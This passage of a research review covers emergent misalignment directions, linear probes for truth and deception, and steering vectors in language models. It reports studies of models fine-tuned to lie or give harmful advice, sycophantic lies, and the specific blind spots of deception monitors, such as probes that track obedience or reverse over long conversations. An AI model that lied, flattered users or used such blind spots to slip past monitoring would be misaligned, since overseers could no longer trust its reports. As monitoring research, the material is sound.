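A very small change could also round to zero, but that would be surprising here, because the secure-code dataset still contains several thousand examples of answering with code. Training on it would have to move the activations less than a thousandth as far as training on insecure code did, relative to the activations' spread. When Betley and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model on secure code, its answer probabilities changed rapidly early in training. The simplest explanation is that Syed's secure-code adapter was not active during the measurement, or had not trained properly. Until someone repeats the control, we can't tell whether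 the experiment found a direction for insecure code or one for fine-tuning on any code.

### What fine-tunes of one model share

The evidence is better when researchers start from one model and vary the training data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI summarise a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues, who took the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers in one fine-tuned model. Adding this vector to the aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned fine-tunes made them more aligned. Those models were all fine-tunes of the same architecture, so the researchers could reuse the vector without mapping it from one model's activation space to another's.

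In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether such fine-tunes also use the same parts of the network. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each of the three resulting models, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activation towards that direction.

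Of 368 candidate attention heads, three were among the top five in all three versions. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand. But the directions came from the same answer pairs, all written by the medical version, which probably made the top fives more alike.

Haseeb and Tahir's behavioural test does not depend on that similarity. They replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model, and had an AI judge rate the answers.

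| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one version into another also recovered 59 to 119% of their usual effect on the model's preference for bad answers over good ones. The tests used only nine prompts, and head positions can't be compared across architectures. But the tests measure harmful advice directly, and the random replacements control for specificity.

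To study why narrow fine-tuning changes a model's answers on other topics, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared the activation shifts it caused on training prompts with those on new prompts. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. They then approximated each new prompt's shift using the main principal components of the shifts on training prompts. With 128 components, the approximations had average cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real shifts at the last prompt token. Fewer components gave worse approximations, so the change was not one constant vector.

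Fine-tuning shifted the activations of new prompts more like those of the training prompts if the two had already overlapped in activation space. This overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well the shifts could be rebuilt at the middle layer, and 26% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for 3% at the middle layer. This part of the study covers activations and does not establish that the shared shifts cause harm.

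*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that in all 12 of its settings, the tuned model's answers were less evil the further a prompt was from the training prompts in the base model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73. Betley and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in the models' answers, where asking for a code format made the insecure-code models more misaligned. So the misalignment spreads widely but unevenly, mostly to prompts that the base model already represents similarly to the training prompts.

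### Similar personas in different families

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) makes the most convincing comparison between model families, and does so without mapping any vectors. It repeats the persona analysis in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, each fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and, separately, on good advice in the same subject. The models fine-tuned on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, while those fine-tuned on good advice almost never did.

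They then compared the two fine-tuned versions with each other, so changes that any fine-tuning on medical advice would cause should largely cancel out. Syed's experiment lacked this comparison. In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

About a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected caused misalignment when used to steer the benign versions of the models. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, and they liken it to the toxic persona in GPT-4o. In Qwen, the strongest feature reached only 16%. Features picked at random almost never caused misalignment, even though they came from the same pool of features that harmful training had strengthened most.

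The top feature concerns propagandistic praise in Llama but rigid views on gender in Gemma 2. The researchers chose which features to test by reading their descriptions and looking for themes from earlier work, so some of the resemblance between model families comes from this selection.

One of their experiments transfers misalignment through text instead of activations. They collected web documents that strongly activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature, had another model write question-and-answer pairs based on them, and trained Gemma 2 on the pairs. Gemma 2 then gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, compared with up to 7.1% when the pairs were based on one of its own features. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect. The two models evidently react to similar material, though both come from Google.

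*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also produced broad misalignment in several model families, using vectors based on the differences between fine-tuned and base models. The severity varied considerably with model size and layer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives reason to doubt that a single universal quantity underlies these results. It scored eight behaviours separately in eight open models. All eight models became less coherent after fine-tuning, which can distort a misalignment rate that counts only coherent answers.

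Different fine-tunes of the same model share a misalignment direction that works across them. In one small Qwen model, they also share some of the attention heads that help produce it. Researchers have repeatedly found effective directions with similar themes in different model families, but they had to find them separately in each model. Only one test has mapped a misalignment direction from one family to another with controls for whether the effect was specific to that direction, and it did not show that the direction itself mattered.

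## Truth and deception, and directions that reverse in conversation

A lie is harder to spot than a refusal or harmful advice, because the reader may not know the truth and the text may contain no other sign of the lie. A direction for dishonesty would therefore be especially useful for monitoring, and researchers have looked for one since 2022. They have found many directions that separate truth from falsehood in one setting but fail, or even reverse, in another.

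### From true statements to a truth direction

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found truth directions without using any labels, by searching for directions along which one of the answers "yes" and "no" to the same question is classified as true and the other as false. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" that also worked on other topics and sentence structures. One explanation is that true statements tend to occur near other true statements in training text. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that an earlier group's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same kind of statement. For example, a probe might respond only to whether Paris and France are associated, and would then get "Paris is not in France" wrong.

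Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed that the objection holds only at some depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. From the middle layers on, it classified both kinds well. Bürger and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that truth is represented along two directions, one of which reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and fades in later ones. The two are about equally strong at layer 12, which the 2024 study had examined. Truth directions for arithmetic emerge in later layers than those for simple facts, and probes transfer less well to statements that take several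 steps to check.

### A false statement is not the same as a deception

These probes estimate whether the model treats a statement as false, which is different from whether the model is deceiving someone. A model that trades on an inside tip can mislead its manager using only true sentences, by giving a sound public reason for the trade and leaving out the tip. A model can also write false sentences without deceiving anyone, for instance in a novel.

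Suppose a model's activations have three coordinates, where the first represents whether a statement is false and the second whether the model intends to mislead. A probe trained on true and false textbook statements learns the direction (1, 0, 0). A misleading answer made up of true sentences has the activation (0, 4, 0), which projects to 0, so the probe misses it. A line of fiction has the activation (4, 0, 0), which projects to 4, so the probe wrongly flags it as deceptive. A monitor for deception needs the direction (0, 1, 0), which can't be learned from textbook statements, however many there are, because none of them involve an intent to mislead.

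Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on instructions instead of facts and tested them in Llama 3.3 70B. Their main training set paired the same true scientific statements with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. Since the statements are true in both cases, the probe can't learn to recognise falsehood and has to learn something about the instruction. The researchers scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens, and set the threshold for flagging deception so that about 1% of ordinary harmless replies would exceed it. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies in a role-play test, and good results on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

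Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the headline rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all the harmless replies instead of from each reply's average. When they set the threshold as described, detection in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

False alarms are another problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, which suggests that they partly detect creative writing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves emphasised that probes are not yet robust, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026).

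### Liars' Bench and the lie "I don't know"

Kretschmar and colleagues published a harder test, Liars' Bench, in November 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, produced by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. On most of the datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

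In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC of 0.12 here, so it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer was good at ranking these lies above honest replies, but it flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. An AI judge that read the transcripts was the best detector on the benchmark overall, but it could not detect these lies either, because whether "I do not know the answer" is true depends only on what the model knows.

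Such a lie can also make a detector look better than it is. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial reaches an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues tested difference-in-means directions that contrast deceptive characters with honest ones, all played by the model. On three of the four models, one such direction ranked the benchmark's lies better than probes trained on a single dataset did. To control for wording, they then compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, with the same sentence used for every lie and honest reply. In this comparison, their main character-based directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen.

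To build a direction for knowledge itself, they then wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, put the same denial after every question, and took the difference in means between the two sets. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. It may capture more than knowledge, because the two sets of questions also differ in topic and form, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The results are still poor for practical use. With thresholds that flagged 1% of a dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies in any model.

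Some of the failures may be due to errors in the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the answer key for another Liars' Bench dataset, in which Llama gives wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions. The model's labels conflicted with 34% of the benchmark's labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest replies. If the key is wrong, some "lies" are correct answers, and even a perfect detector would score badly on them.

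### Capability helps, until the model has learned to lie

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, ran the broadest test across model sizes. They prompted 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they could answer correctly, and compared four detectors:

- The instruction probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's method.
- The follow-up probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied.
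- A classifier uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.
- An AI judge reads the reply and the model's written reasoning.

All four worked better in more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a general capability index. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern over a smaller range. Its deception probes were at chance in 1.5-billion-parameter models and reached 70 to 80% accuracy in models above 7 billion. But size alone predicts little among larger models. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) was 0.87 in Qwen 3 14B, 0.74 in Qwen 3 32B, 0.95 in Gemma 4 31B and 0.84 in Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters.

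Safety researchers worry about lies that a model would tell because of something it learned in training, and prompted lies are a convenient substitute. Some models have been fine-tuned to lie, but it is hard to show that they believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues addressed this by training 13 versions of two Qwen models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning. One version states in its reasoning that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender.

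| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the models' reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, where chance is 0.5, but the researchers had selected these models because they stated their beliefs in their reasoning.

The probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers merely prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret, the instruction probe performed at chance, so it can't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

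### One truth direction or many

The mixed results have led to a dispute over whether models have one truth direction or a separate one for each kind of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both. They tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

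Two kinds of lying did not fit the pattern, with AUCs of about 0.55. In one, the model abandons its own answer to a science question because a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the other, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and the researchers count a true statement as the lie. With those labels, a probe for literal truth should have an AUC close to 0, and a probe for meeting the user's expectations should have one close to 1. The near-chance result suggests that the probes don't cleanly track either literal truth or the user's expectations.

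A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist, but a probe could do this even if the model had no common variable for truth. For example, if the model represented factual truth only in the first coordinate and sycophantic lying only in the second, a probe along (1, 1) would detect both. They suggest something similar, because steering with the general direction slightly weakened Llama 3.1 8B's preference for correct answers, while most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened it. However, all the test questions were factual, which favours the directions for factual truth.

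They also found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether one probe will work on another's data. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a modified version explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it is no surprise that it predicts how well one can stand in for the other. The gap between the two figures is still a useful warning. The activations varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and two probes can look almost perpendicular because they differ in dimensions where nothing varies.

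Assistant training seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the assistant-trained one, and smaller Llama and Qwen models showed the same tendency. Assistant training hardly affected the geometry of emotions in Gemma, so the effect of this training may depend on how directly it rewards or punishes the behaviour.

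Boxo and colleagues repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction and trained another, and found between 20 and almost 100 directions that encode deception. This count does not settle the dispute because, as with refusal, many directions can carry information about one underlying variable. It is also unclear how best to classify lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and found that no type was consistently best across datasets and layers.

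The usual remedy is more varied training data, though it doesn't always help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains more flexible probes on what it describes as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far, and tests them on long transcripts of sabotage. When Cooney and colleagues gave the instruction probe more varied training data, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe transfers between model families when the activations are described in a way that doesn't depend on each model's axes. However, its lying prompts were longer than its honesty prompts, and results across families were mixed once the lengths matched.

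### When a probe tracks obedience instead of truth

In most training sets for lie detectors, dishonest replies differ from honest ones in several ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these differences by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. It collected 8,916 replies and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual role as the Assistant.

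Most earlier probes did well when each reply followed the system prompt that had produced it. In that setup, a probe could tell true replies from false ones by the system prompt alone, because only the false replies followed a prompt that assigned a character. When the researchers placed both replies after the same character's prompt, some of the probes did far worse.

| Probe in Llama 3.3 70B (AUC) | Original prompts | Same character's prompt | Obedience test |
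|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The obedience test explains much of this. It compares a correct reply that breaks a formatting instruction with a wrong reply that follows it. For example, the prompt might ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the replies would be "(13)" and "[11]". Every earlier probe scored the wrong, obedient reply higher, except one that ranked replies backwards on the original prompts. Assistants learn to follow instructions and to tell the truth at the same time, so a probe can easily learn one instead of the other.

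The new probe is trained on the same simple statements as older ones, plus questions in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. The researchers designed this data to help the probe pass the obedience test, so its perfect score there is expected. The character tests provide better evidence, and the probe's AUC on them was at least 0.900 across all three models. In Gemma 4 31B, though, the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones but only 0.171 when both replies followed the same character's prompt, so some other confusion must be involved. The experiments also covered only single exchanges.

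### Directions that reverse within a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens to a truth direction over several exchanges, mainly in the tuned Gemma 3 27B. They wrote sets of yes-or-no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

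They appended each question to the conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a logistic regression on the general questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and used it to compute a margin score:

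$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers to question $q_i$, and $\phi$ is the probe's score. Suppose the factual answers to two questions score 3 and 2, and the non-factual ones −2 and −1. The margin is 5 + 3 = 8. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 0 for the factual answers and 2 and 1 for the others, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe now rates the false answers as more factual.

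The first test used a conversation of only three exchanges. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for opposite answers, and two examples followed, including a claim that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The margin for general science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

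Like von Klinski's team, Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to detect which answer the prompt called for. They added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and retrained the probe, so that it had to use a direction that stays correct whether or not the prompt inverts the answers. They used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part. One was a published discussion in which a model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a model enthuses about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative. The probe could first detect factuality a little over a third of the way through the network, and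 the pattern was much the same at every later layer.

Gemma's own answers changed along with the probe's verdicts.

| Share of questions Gemma 3 27B answers correctly | No conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
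| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Whether Gemma has qualia is not settled, so a "wrong" answer to that question is one that differs from the label the researchers chose. They included the chakras conversation because its questions have less ambiguous answers, and the reversal was complete in that conversation.

Stories had much less effect. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the representations, and a story about a language model named like the tested one becoming conscious moved them only somewhat more. The strong reversals came when the text presented the model as making the claim, so reading about a claim is evidently not enough to produce them.

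### Larger models reverse more

The reversal was strongest in Gemma 3 27B, somewhat weaker in the 12B version and slight in the 4B version. This complicates monitoring, because more capable models are also the ones in which lie detectors tend to work better on prompted lies. Better context tracking may explain both results, by giving a probe a clearer signal and also allowing a conversation to change that signal more. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the 4B model may simply process long contexts less well. The trend is based on two conversations and three sizes of one model family.

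They also tested Qwen 3 14B, from a second model family, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no prior conversation, so they had no reliable baseline for measuring a reversal. They could reproduce only the opposite-day result, with more noise. It is therefore still unknown whether long conversations reverse truth directions in models other than Gemma 3.

The effect of steering could also reverse. This test required activations from before the answer, so the researchers fitted a new direction to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often, but after the chakras conversation it made Gemma say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, steering worked normally, so steering that works in one long context may fail in another.

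### Playing a role or changing a belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which is hard to describe as a change of belief. Replayed scripts also had about the same effect as a conversation that Gemma had taken part in. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin in the chakras conversation partly recovered.

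The probe may instead respond to whether an answer agrees with what the current speaker has been saying, which would explain the same results. With no conversation, that speaker is the honest Assistant, so the answers that agree with it are also the factual ones. Training the probe on opposite-day examples rules out simple obedience as an explanation, but not this one. If this explanation is right, the probe never measured factuality, whereas on the first account it did, but the answers represented as factual changed. The experiments don't distinguish the two accounts, and either would be equally bad for a monitor that uses the probe.

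Other studies of role-play disagree about how much it changes what a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested claims that those people believed but that are false today. On a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1, fine-tuning Llama to speak as the character moved such claims by only 0.05. Prompting also had little effect. When challenged, Llama dropped most of these claims and defended 14%. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect. In a Llama model fine-tuned to be misaligned, false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities moved by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims tested.

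*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) reports that a one-line prompt telling a model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican was enough to give truth and morality probes a matching political slant on controversial statements. In Llama 3.1 8B, words nearer the liberal end of a political axis were also nearer "good" under the liberal prompt (r = 0.75), and the relation reversed under the conservative one. The changes were similar in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The differences between the two prompts in the angles between 33 concept directions correlated at 0.84 on average between models.

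The subject matter may account for part of the disagreement. A prompted role seems to shift contested claims easily but settled facts very little. This does not explain the chakras result, but in that conversation the model appeared to have been making claims about the same topic as the questions. Sturgeon's prompts described a character's identity, era and knowledge, and some of their other tests supplied only biographical facts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) studies a third case, where the user openly tells Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B to deceive. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, it found that probes follow the answer the model was told to give instead of the truth.

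### Monitoring a moving direction

A truth probe is meant to flag when a model outputs a statement that it represents as false. In the chakras conversation, the probe's classifications reversed along with Gemma's answers, so it would not have flagged the false answers when they began. The situation is similar when a chatbot leads a user into a delusion, and such conversations tend to be long.

Periodically checking the probe on general facts with known answers would have missed the reversals in these conversations, because the probe still classified those facts correctly. The check would have to use questions on the topic under discussion, which an operator rarely has ready. Methods that don't use labels are no safer. When Lampinen and colleagues tried Burns's method, the directions it found often performed below chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

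Training probes on long conversations might help, as adding opposite-day examples did for opposite day, but each such fix covers only the confusions that someone has already thought of. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception, which a capable model would plan and conceal, because there are no examples with reliable labels. A detector might generalise to such cases, but until someone shows that it does, its alarm is weak grounds for a step as serious as halting a model's deployment.

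## Steering tested across many models and behaviours

A long conversation can reverse the effect of steering, as it did in Gemma 3. A steering vector can also have opposite effects on two ordinary questions about the same subject. Studies of a single behaviour can easily miss these reversals because they tend to report an average over many prompts in a few models the researchers chose. Comparisons across dozens of behaviours or models give a better idea of how often steering works.

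### One vector, opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets cover one trait each, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Every question has one answer that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The outcome was

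$$m = \text{logit}(\text{answer with the trait}) - \text{logit}(\text{answer without it}),$$

where a logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Steering towards the trait should raise $m$.

The effect varied widely between questions. For several traits, the vector lowered $m$ on almost half of the questions. An average can hide these decreases. For example, if a vector raises $m$ by 3 on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average effect is +1.

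Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the options so that "A" and "B" showed the trait equally often, which should have kept the vector from favouring either letter. Steering still worked better when the answer showing the trait had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. Balancing the examples can't fix this, because the bias is in how strongly the model responds to the vector on each question.

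The researchers also applied the vectors under new instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer usually remained so (the rank correlation was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen). The vectors tended to transfer less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This correlation is weak but inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't otherwise do.

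### Agreement among the examples

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in 36 such datasets, using the same Llama model. On average, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. They could predict much of this variation from the examples used to build the vector.

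For each pair of examples, let $d_i$ be the activation with the trait's answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector $s$ is the mean of these differences. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and that mean:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i \cdot s}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

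Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and there are four pairs of examples for each of two behaviours.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4), (3, −4) | (4, 3), (4, −3), (−3, 4), (−3, −4) |
| Their mean, the steering vector | (3.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Cosine similarities with the mean | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Agreement | 0.7 | 0.1 |

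The recipe returns a steering vector for each behaviour, and all eight differences have length 5. But two of the differences for behaviour B point away from its steering vector. If those two differences reflect how the model represents the behaviour on those inputs, adding the vector will make the behaviour less likely on them.

In Llama, higher agreement predicted both a larger average effect and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Disagreement also shortens the vector, because the differences partly cancel. In the example, a typical difference is 1.4 times as long as the vector for behaviour A and 10 times as long as the vector for behaviour B. Braun found that this ratio was also higher in the real datasets for traits that were hard to steer.

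Another predictor was how cleanly the two sets of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this as the distance between the projected means divided by the typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

If the two sets' projections average 3 and −3 with a standard deviation of 1, $d'$ is 6 and the sets hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 6, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. The traits that were easy to steer had tight, separate clusters.

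More examples don't solve the problem. For most datasets, the vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the one built from 500. For behaviour B, more pairs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of (0.5, 0), which would still steer poorly.

Changing the prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same trait ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no prompt type was clearly best. Quite different directions can therefore steer about equally well, as in the refusal experiments. These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well agreement predicts success in longer answers.

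### Three methods in up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three published steering methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had tested only a handful of models.

One of the three, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual and doesn't add a vector. It uses the logit lens, which applies a model's final output matrix to an earlier layer's activation to see which next token that layer would predict. DoLa then favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Across ten models, even with the best settings for each, accuracy at picking the one correct answer on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B, but fell from 44%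 to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. The original study had reported results only for Llama 1.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across the layers. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay near zero for most of the network and then rise at the same layer. Comparing the last layer with an earlier one therefore does little to show which answer is correct.

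The other two methods compress worked examples into a vector. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model usually continues with "small", and the vector is meant to produce the same answer without the examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the model's activation. A task vector is a whole activation taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without them. The team tried 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation, and compared each result with the model's accuracy given five examples.

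| Share of model-task pairs that reach | Half of five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, tuned settings | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

The study reports these shares instead of the number of models that improved. The figures are generous because they use the best layer for each pair. Even so, about a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half the target with tuned function vectors.

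Function vectors also rely on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. This failed in Mistral 7B v0.3, where the vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Function vectors and task vectors both need some layer at which the model responds to the vector, but some models didn't respond at any layer, and the best layer differed widely between models and tasks. Assistant training usually helped function vectors but hurt task vectors. The researchers compared the models' architectures and found no feature that explained the failures.

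These failures don't directly undermine the refusal results, because naming capital cities is very different from refusing a request and neither vector is a plain difference in means. But they show that success in three or four models is weak evidence that steering will work in another.

### Steering compared with prompting

A developer who wants a model to behave differently can also ask it to, or train it further. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with these options for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. An AI judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, as when an answer talks only about the bridge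 and ignores the question.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning on activations (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights (2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
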